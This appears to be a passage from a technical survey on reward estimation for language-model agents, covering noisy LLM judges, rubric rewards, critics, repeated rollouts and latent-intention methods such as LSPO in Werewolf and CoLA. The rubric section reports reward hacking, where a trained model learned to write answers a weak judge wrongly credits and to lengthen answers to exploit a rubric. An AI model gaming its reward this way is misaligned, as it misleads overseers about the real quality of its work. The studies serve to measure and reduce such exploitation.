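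Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared artificial noise with a language model's errors. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write short Python programs, each scored by three tests. In one condition, for each group of attempts at a problem, they reversed all the test results with a probability of 20 percent. This reverses every advantage in the group one time in five, so the average signal is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ times its original size. Late in training, the average score was within one point of the 89.0 percent reached without noise, although the confidence interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

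Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 90.0 percent with real tests, 87.1 percent with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 percent with a 4-billion-parameter judge. They ran each judge only once, and the judges differ both in how often they err and in the kinds of errors they make. The result therefore shows that a weak judge can lower the score substantially, but not how much of the drop comes from systematic errors.

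### Scoring the same text again

A trained reward model gives the same text the same score every time, but a language model acting as a judge usually samples its answer at random, which adds noise to its scores. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models judge the same material three times. When the task was to pick the better of two conversations or declare a tie, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 percent of cases.

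On a simpler task, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its article. The table gives their accuracy in percent, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries.

| Judge | One run | Majority of three runs | Random sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

A majority vote across runs removes some random error, but most mistakes remain. Switching off sampling makes the judge output its most probable answer, which removes disagreement between runs without making the judge more accurate. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

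Small fluctuations in a judge's scores matter when the responses are close in quality. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores per response and found that they changed with the random seed and clustered near the top of the scale. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that, for GRPO, the noise has to be small relative to the true differences within a group of attempts. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for the true scores and 0.1 for the judge's noise, only 20 percent of the variance in the scores reflects quality. Averaging four runs of the judge raises this to 50 percent.

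*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives a formula for comparing one score of a response with the average of $n$ scores of another. If the true gap is $\Delta$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of ranking the two correctly is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a gap as large as the noise, the chance is 76 percent with one score each and 81 percent with $n = 4$. Averaging four scores on both sides would raise it to 92 percent. All of these figures assume that the judge is right on average.

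### Rubrics

A rubric breaks a judgement into a list of criteria. For each criterion $k$, with weight $w_k$, a judge decides whether the response meets it ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). If all weights are positive, the reward is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A response that meets criteria with weights 3 and 1 but misses one with weight 2 gets 4/6, or 0.67. A rubric for bargaining could include a criterion against false claims.

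Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable rubric-based rewards remain as a model learns from them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit.

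| Training judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

"Wrongly credited" means that all three checking models rejected the credit. The rise under the weak judge suggests that the model learned to produce answers that the judge would wrongly credit, since random errors would not become more common during training. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

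A strong judge does not make up for an incomplete rubric. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, so longer answers could score higher. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to reduce the reward for exploiting the rubric in such ways by scoring each group of attempts on a random subset of the criteria.

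Even with the same rubric, the choice of judge affects the result. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with five different judges. Its scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. Two of the judges led to scores of 0.296 and 0.338 when used alone, and averaging their rewards during training led to 0.307. Ignoring the roughly 5 percent of attempts on which these two disagreed most raised the score to 0.347, which suggests that a few unreliable rewards caused much of the harm.

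Liu and colleagues also found that training with one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, led the model to write very long answers. After training, 97 percent of answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, up from about 4 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same judge as their strong judge, so a judge that is accurate on individual criteria can still be open to some kinds of exploitation.

### Online ARIA

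For the online version of ARIA in question games, Yang and colleagues train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on group averages to serve as the reward model. It scores the agent's messages in the same number of new games as ArCHer and StarPO played. Every 50 steps, they update the reward model on the latest games. If a step is one of the 150 iterations, the agent learns from only three versions of the reward model: the original and two updates.

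On Twenty Questions and Guess My City, online ARIA's reward rose faster than ArCHer's or StarPO's and stayed higher across iterations. These results appear as curves, and the main tables of results do not include online ARIA.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the lead. Group averages provide a less noisy signal at the start, and updates keep the reward model in line with the agent as it changes. The comparison does not separate these effects from each other or from the benefit of training the reward model on earlier games.

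The averaging may add less here than in offline ARIA because a reward model already pools results. For a group of $n$ messages with rewards $R_i$ and average $\bar R$, the squared error of a single prediction $r$ is

$$\sum_i (R_i - r)^2 = \sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2 + n\,(r - \bar R)^2$$

If the reward model cannot tell the messages apart, its best prediction is $\bar R$, whether it trains on individual results or on their average. If it can, averaging beforehand keeps it from memorizing chance outcomes but also hides real differences between wordings. Training a second reward model on the individual results of the same games would show which effect is larger.

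### Critics that judge whole utterances

ArCHer, which Yifei Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a critic to predict the return of whole utterances. The agent writes token by token, but the critic's estimate for the complete message determines the update. This avoids valuing every token separately and lets training reuse data from earlier games.

A critic can credit a message before the game ends. If $V(s_t)$ is the predicted return before a message and $V(s_{t+1})$ the prediction after the other side has replied, the advantage is

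$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is any immediate reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. In the earlier example of a search agent, a useful search raised the chance of success from 40 to 80 percent. Without discounting, an accurate critic gives that search an advantage of 0.4, even if the agent later answers wrongly. The final outcome alone would give it 0.6 after a success and −0.4 after a failure. But if the critic predicts only 0.5 after useful searches, they all get an advantage of 0.1, however often the agent repeats them.

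A new critic has to learn these values from scratch. *T1* (2026), on training agents for long tasks in a computer terminal, measures how well the critic does this by explained variance. This is the share of the variation in returns that the critic's predictions account for. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the average return scores 0. Without earlier training, the critic started at −33.6, so the variance of its errors was almost 35 times that of the returns. Its score was negative at 30 of 58 logged steps. Training the critic on other tasks beforehand kept the score between 0.71 and 0.86.

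In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a critic with random initial values made the policy collapse immediately, and a warm-up phase prevented this. *ProAct* (2026) attributes the difficulty of training a critic partly to the slowness of language agents, which produce few episodes for it to learn from. In ARIA's experiments, ArCHer's critic trained alone for ten iterations, or 320 games, which may have been too few.

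*SWEET-RL* (2025) learns the advantage of each turn directly from pairs of better and worse trajectories, without predicting returns. *FOCUS* (2026) keeps the critic and corrects it with additional play. It chooses where to continue play from, and its choices reduced the critic's error faster than random ones did. The experiment treated the average of 16 continuations as the true value, but for a game with a 50 percent chance of winning, that average has a standard deviation of 0.125.

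### Several continuations from one point

The trainer can also estimate a message's value without a critic, by playing the rest of the game $M$ times after the message and averaging the results. This average is unbiased, and its variance is that of a single result divided by $M$. It measures the value of this exact wording in this exact conversation, so "60–40" and "40–60" get separate estimates. The method requires restarting the game from the same point, which is easy against a language model but not against a person.

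The computation required grows quickly with the length of the game. If the agent sends $T$ messages per game, running $M$ continuations after each one takes about $M\,T(T-1)/2$ more messages. For ten messages and eight continuations, that is 360 more messages from the agent, plus its opponent's replies.

The same effort could go into new games instead. For $K$ independently sampled messages with $M$ continuations each and a fixed baseline, the variance of the average update is

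$$\frac{1}{K}\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{M}\right)$$

$V_b$ is the variance that would remain if the trainer knew every message's true worth, and $V_w$ is the part due to luck after the message. If reaching a message costs $c$ and each continuation costs $d$, the best number of continuations for a given budget is

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{c\,V_w}{d\,V_b}}$$

or one if the formula gives less. Repeating an opening message saves nothing, since $c$ is close to zero, and a new opening would provide more information. Repetition pays when the point is expensive to reach and the rest of the episode is short.

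Models that reason before answering fit this description. In *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let a model write several lines of reasoning, called thoughts, and several answers after each. The average reward of a thought's answers determines that thought's advantage. The table shows the single-attempt accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems.

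| Thoughts × answers per thought | Seconds per training step | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 1 | 111 | 62.54% | 2.07% |
| 16 × 1 | 225 | 65.13% | 2.93% |
| 4 × 4 | 133 | 70.58% | 3.40% |

Using four answers per thought gave better results than using 16 separate thoughts, and each step took about 60 percent as long. With a different model of 4 billion parameters, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy in mathematics (18.07 and 17.90 percent), but the time saving was still similar.

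Wang and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the variance of a thought's advantage falls in proportion to $1/M$. Adding more thoughts with one answer each cannot reduce this variance below a positive minimum. They conclude that repeated answers may be necessary for accurate advantages. However, this minimum applies only to a single thought's advantage. The update averages over all thoughts, and by the formula above its variance falls as $K$ grows, even with one answer per thought.

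### Which cases get more trials

A trainer can give some cases more trials than others. In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) distribute a fixed number of attempts among the questions in a batch. They first treat every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update this belief as results come in. To get both successes and failures on as many questions as possible, they use a table computed before training to choose which question gets the next attempt.

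When Moradi Kalarde and colleagues added this method to ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of model and dataset with the same total number of attempts. The gains ranged from 0.15 to 11.18 percentage points, with a median of 3.5. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they compared six allocation goals by accuracy on the test sets and reported the gains for the best overall.

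Zhang and colleagues add attempts only where all earlier attempts have failed, and they discard many attempts before the update. Their method reduced total training computation by about 48 percent without lowering accuracy.

Stopping at a success can bias the reward estimate. If the true success rate is 10 percent and a trainer stops at the first success, the observed share of successes averages 26 percent. A trainer who needs an accurate estimate should fix the number of trials in advance or correct for the stopping rule.

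### Matching a group of 50

Suppose an intention group has 50 messages, each from one game, with an average win rate of 50 percent. If all wordings are equally good, the group average has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. Estimating a single message's win rate with the same precision takes 50 continuations, or 2,500 for all 50 messages.

If the wordings differ in their true win rates, fewer than 50 continuations of one message are enough to match the accuracy of the group average. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of those win rates. As an estimate for one message, the group average has a mean squared error of $\tau^2 + (0.25 - \tau^2)/50$, while the average of $M$ continuations of that message has a mean squared error of $(0.25 - \tau^2)/M$.

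| Standard deviation of true win rates in the group | Continuations needed to match the group average |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50 |
| 5 points | 34 |
| 10 points | 17 |
| 20 points | 5 |

If the groups are good, it is therefore hard to find a method that needs less computation than group averages, but a handful of continuations can replace a poor group. The table below compares the four ways of estimating a message's worth.

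| Method | Data needed | Type of error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages | Many games with similar messages and histories | Luck, which shrinks as groups grow, and a bias from real differences within groups | Low: embeddings and clustering |
| Reward model | Scored or compared messages, with new ones as the agent changes | Systematic errors shared by similar texts, which the agent can exploit | Training and running a second network |
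| Critic | Many games before its predictions are useful, then a steady supply | Wrong predictions that carry over to earlier turns, especially at the start | A second network and a warm-up phase |
| Repeated trials | Several continuations from the same point | Luck only, if the number of trials is fixed; variance falls as $1/M$ | High: $M$ times the rest of the game for each message |

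## Choosing the intention first and the wording second

ARIA sorts messages into groups after the agent has written them. An agent can also work the other way round. It first picks an intention $z$ from a small set, such as "concede" or "hold firm", and a language model then puts it into words. The probability of an intention together with a particular message is the product of the two choices:

$$\pi(z, a \mid s) = \pi_\theta(z \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, z)$$

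If the agent concedes with probability 0.4 and then uses a certain sentence with probability 0.001, that combination has a probability of 0.0004.

In the simplest version, training changes only the choice of intention:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t (G_t - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid s_t)$$

The wording still affects the return $G_t$, but it adds no score term to the update, because $p(a \mid s, z)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$. On average, this update equals the policy gradient for such an agent. By contrast, averaging rewards for an ordinary model drops the part of the gradient that would improve the wording.

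Choosing the intention first helps because intentions recur. If 1,000 opening choices are spread evenly over ten intentions, each gets about 100 trials, which is enough to tell win rates of 50 and 70 percent apart, but not 50 and 60 percent. The signal also weakens less. In the earlier calculation with a separate parameter for every option, 1,000 sentences required batches of about 98,900 games, compared with 890 for ten intentions.

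These counts apply to a single situation, such as the opening. Over three turns, an agent with ten intentions can choose among 1,000 sequences of them, so the network that picks the intention still has to apply what it learns in one conversation to others.

### Text games, haggling and Diplomacy

Early systems chose among prewritten sentences. In 2015, Ji He and colleagues built a network that scored each option a text game offered and usually picked one with a high score. In the harder of their two games, its average final reward was 11.2, compared with 5.2 for the best alternative network. Their network still earned 10.5 after two people reworded the options.

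*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) separates strategy from wording in haggling over second-hand goods. Simple rules reduce each message to a "dialogue act", an intent plus its details. For example, "Can you lower the price some? How about 150?" becomes propose(150). A trained network picks the next act from fewer than ten intents and a range of prices. The program then finds a sentence that people used for the same intent in a similar context and fills in the price.

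This design distinguishes between different amounts, which embeddings often fail to do. But the acts leave out much of what is said. In one printed conversation about a used television, the seller asks for 245 dollars and offers free delivery to a nearby buyer. The act is just counter(245), so the network can't learn whether the delivery offer helped. The rules are also crude. For example, "No problem, deal" can't count as agreement because it contains "no".

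The team reports that reinforcement learning on acts avoided the ungrammatical or repetitive language that training on words often produces. People who negotiated with the team's systems found them more human-like than earlier ones.

*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) uses a network that learns the intentions itself. One part of the network takes the conversation as input and selects an intention $z$, and another turns $z$ into words. Reinforcement learning changes only the first part, so a conversation with ten turns of twenty words has ten choices to credit instead of 200. The variance bound for REINFORCE grows with the number of choices and would therefore fall by a factor of 20 if the scores had similar lengths.

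Such a set of hidden, or "latent", actions can be large. If $z$ consists of ten variables with five values each, it has almost ten million combinations, but the network outputs only 50 probabilities, five for each variable.

Zhao and colleagues beat the previous best result by 18.2 percentage points on MultiWoz, a collection of conversations in which a system makes recommendations and provides information. They trained the system by replaying recorded conversations, so the customer's next message stayed the same whatever the system wrote. Bargaining is harder than this because the other side reacts to what the system writes.

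Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used sentences as intentions for a simulated robot task. One network picks an instruction about how to arrange objects, and another spends five steps carrying it out. They note that the number of possible instructions grows exponentially, but many mean the same thing and differ only in synonyms or grammar. The network that carries out instructions learned from more than 10,000 wordings of 600 instructions, while the one that picks them needed only 80 instructions in the simpler setting and 240 in the more varied one. The method solved all three of the simpler tasks, while ordinary reinforcement learning solved two. The researchers acknowledge that instructions made for one domain give the agent much of the structure in advance.

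Cicero, Meta's 2022 agent for the board game Diplomacy, applied the idea to negotiation between several players. A strategic module first decides which moves to aim for, and a dialogue module then writes messages that fit them. The rules of Diplomacy supply a finite list of moves, so Cicero's designers did not have to invent the intentions, but a game that consists mostly of talk has no such list.

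### Werewolf

*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) builds its list from the agent's own statements. Its version of Werewolf has seven players, two of whom are secretly Werewolves. Each night the Werewolves choose someone to eliminate, a Seer checks one player's role and a Doctor protects one player. Each day the remaining players each speak once, then vote one player out. The village wins by removing both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

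The method, latent space policy optimization (LSPO), repeats three steps:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct plays 1,000 games against itself. Before each statement in the discussion, it writes three strategically different candidates and uses one at random. A clustering algorithm then uses embeddings from the same model as in ARIA to sort the statements into three strategies for Werewolves and two for each other role.
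2. LSPO replaces every statement with the number of its strategy. Votes and night-time actions stay as they are. An algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization then looks for a good policy in this smaller game.
3. The language model trains on pairs of candidate statements, using DPO, to favour the better strategy in each situation. It then plays another 1,000 games, and the number of strategies for each role rises by one.

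In the second step, the regret of a strategy is how much better a player would have done by choosing it than by following the current policy, added up over past rounds. If $R^+(z)$ is the regret with negative values set to zero, the next policy chooses strategy $z$ with probability

$$\frac{R^+(z)}{\sum_{z'} R^+(z')}$$

Regrets of 30, 10 and −20 give probabilities of 75, 25 and 0 percent. The result is often a mixture, which suits a game of deception, since a Werewolf who always claims to be the Seer is easy to recognize. (Xu and colleagues write that the third step prefers statements with lower regret. By their own formula, higher regret marks the better strategy, so this is probably a slip.)

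The smaller game needs no language model, so the algorithm can play it many times with little compute. But a clumsy lie and a convincing one count as the same move in this game. Even in the third round, Werewolves have only five strategies and the other roles four, which is too few to record which of the six other players a speaker accuses.

The strategies changed in a sensible way. In the first round, one group of the Werewolves' statements gave away their own role. This group later disappeared, and new groups contained invented Seer results and defences of the other Werewolf.

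The table shows the percentage of games won against the final LSPO agent. ReAct and ReCon rely on prompts alone. SLA has a language model propose statements and trains a policy to choose among them. The Cicero-like agent chooses from 13 fixed intentions, such as "claim to be a Seer", with a separate entry for targeting each player.

| Agent | As Werewolves | As the village |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58 | 16 |
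| ReCon | 60 | 16 |
| Cicero-like | 66 | 21 |
| SLA | 69 | 25 |
| LSPO, round 1 | 54 | 18 |
| LSPO, round 2 | 63 | 23 |
| LSPO, round 3 | 73 | 27 |

Each figure comes from 100 games, so the standard error of a difference is about 6 points. The final agent's leads over SLA, 4 points as Werewolves and 2 as the village, could easily be chance. Its 19-point improvement as Werewolves since the first round is much less likely to be chance. After one round, LSPO was still behind the agent with 13 fixed intentions, so its clusters were not better than the fixed intentions from the start.

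Xu and colleagues also tested a version that is closer to choosing the intention first. It picks a strategy from the solved game and prompts the original language model with earlier statements of that kind. It won 63 percent of games as Werewolves and 25 percent as the village, compared with 70 and 30 percent for an agent with one round of retraining. The retrained agent won more often in both roles, but each gap is only about one standard error.

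In the full system, the retrained model writes its statements directly, so the separate choice of strategy mainly serves to decide what the model should learn. The model learns little about wording this way, because when a role has two strategies, at least two of the three candidates must share a strategy, and regret can't rank those two.

### Latent actions for single tokens

*Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoLA, which makes the hidden choice at every token instead of once per message. An auxiliary network uses the next token of a training text to assign one of 64 codes to that step. A language model learns to predict the token from the earlier text and the code, and a policy network learns to predict the code from the earlier text alone. Reinforcement learning then changes only the policy network.

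Given a code, the language model always outputs its most probable token, so there are at most 64 possible next tokens at each step. For a twenty-token message, this reduces the number of possible messages from about $10^{102}$ to $10^{36}$, still far too many for messages to recur. The limit of 64 does not necessarily narrow the agent's behaviour, since the branching factors measured for ordinary models ranged from about 1.2 to 12. Jia and colleagues found that randomly chosen codes produced more varied texts than ordinary sampling.

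CoLA is built from Llama-3.1-8B, with an auxiliary network of 1 billion parameters and a policy network of 2 billion. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems it solved in a mathematics test from 41.0 to 42.4 percent. An ordinary version of Llama went from 36.0 to 38.2 percent. CoLA gained 1.4 points and the ordinary model 2.2, so this result doesn't show that latent actions made learning from rewards more efficient.

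The results on agent tasks are more favourable to CoLA. In ALFWorld, reinforcement learning raised CoLA's score by 2.2 points on familiar types of task and left the ordinary model's unchanged, while both gained 3.7 points on unfamiliar types. In ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science experiments, CoLA gained 3.7 points on familiar types and 1.4 on unfamiliar ones, while the ordinary model gained 1.0 on familiar types and lost 1.9 on unfamiliar ones.

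Leaving the language model unchanged also protected it from a flawed reward model. Trainers usually add a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. When Jia and colleagues removed this penalty, the ordinary model asked for clarification when told to find Africa's longest river, whereas CoLA named the Nile. In a comparison judged by GPT-4, CoLA without the penalty beat CoLA with it an average of 52.7 percent of the time, while the ordinary model without the penalty beat the same model with it 3.5 percent of the time.

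In *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to models that also read images, using 128 codes. Replies averaged about 200 tokens, and their quality was measured by dividing a judge's rating of the model's reply by the same judge's rating of a reference reply. Across four training algorithms, latent actions raised this ratio by an average of 0.056 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.024 for one with 7 billion. Training took 8 percent longer. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Li and colleagues leave larger models to future work. They also don't know what the codes mean, so it would be misleading to call them intentions.

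### Few options, fixed wording

A small set of intentions is easy to explore. A model that concedes in 99 percent of its openings holds firm in only about ten of 1,000 games, no matter how many ways it can phrase a refusal. A trainer who controls the choice of intention can make the model hold firm more often.

Choosing the intention first also makes planning easier, as the solved version of Werewolf shows. Jia and colleagues used CoLA's codes to search through possible continuations, with a separate 72-billion-parameter model judging the results. Their best search scored 68.2 percent on the mathematics test, compared with 63.2 percent for the best search of the same kind with the ordinary model.

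Choosing the intention first limits what the agent can learn. If the set contains only "concede" and "hold firm", the agent cannot learn to offer free delivery in exchange for a higher price unless the wording model happens to do so by itself. ARIA's groups can also obscure such an offer, but its model can still write it. LSPO loosens the limit by forming new groups in every round, but it can only find strategies that the language model has already tried.

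Fixed wording sets another ceiling, because the agent can't learn to prefer the most effective phrasing of an intention. The trainer can let the reward change the wording as well, which adds the missing score:

$$(G_t - b)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(z_t \mid s_t) + \nabla \log p(a_t \mid s_t, z_t)\big)$$

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) does this for reasoning. The model first writes a short sequence of reserved tokens, then the answer, and GRPO updates both. In bargaining, the added term would let the agent learn better phrasing, but it would also bring back the noise from sentences that occur only once.

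The wording may also fail to express the chosen intention. Suppose firm openings win 60 percent of games and concessions win 50 percent, but the language model writes the wrong one 30 percent of the time. The agent then wins 57 percent of games when it chooses a firm opening and 53 percent when it chooses a concession. These rates are correct for this agent, but detecting the smaller gap takes about 2,400 games with each intention instead of 385. A program that classifies the finished message and requests a new one when it doesn't match the intention could prevent many of these mismatches. ARIA avoids this problem because it labels what the agent wrote.
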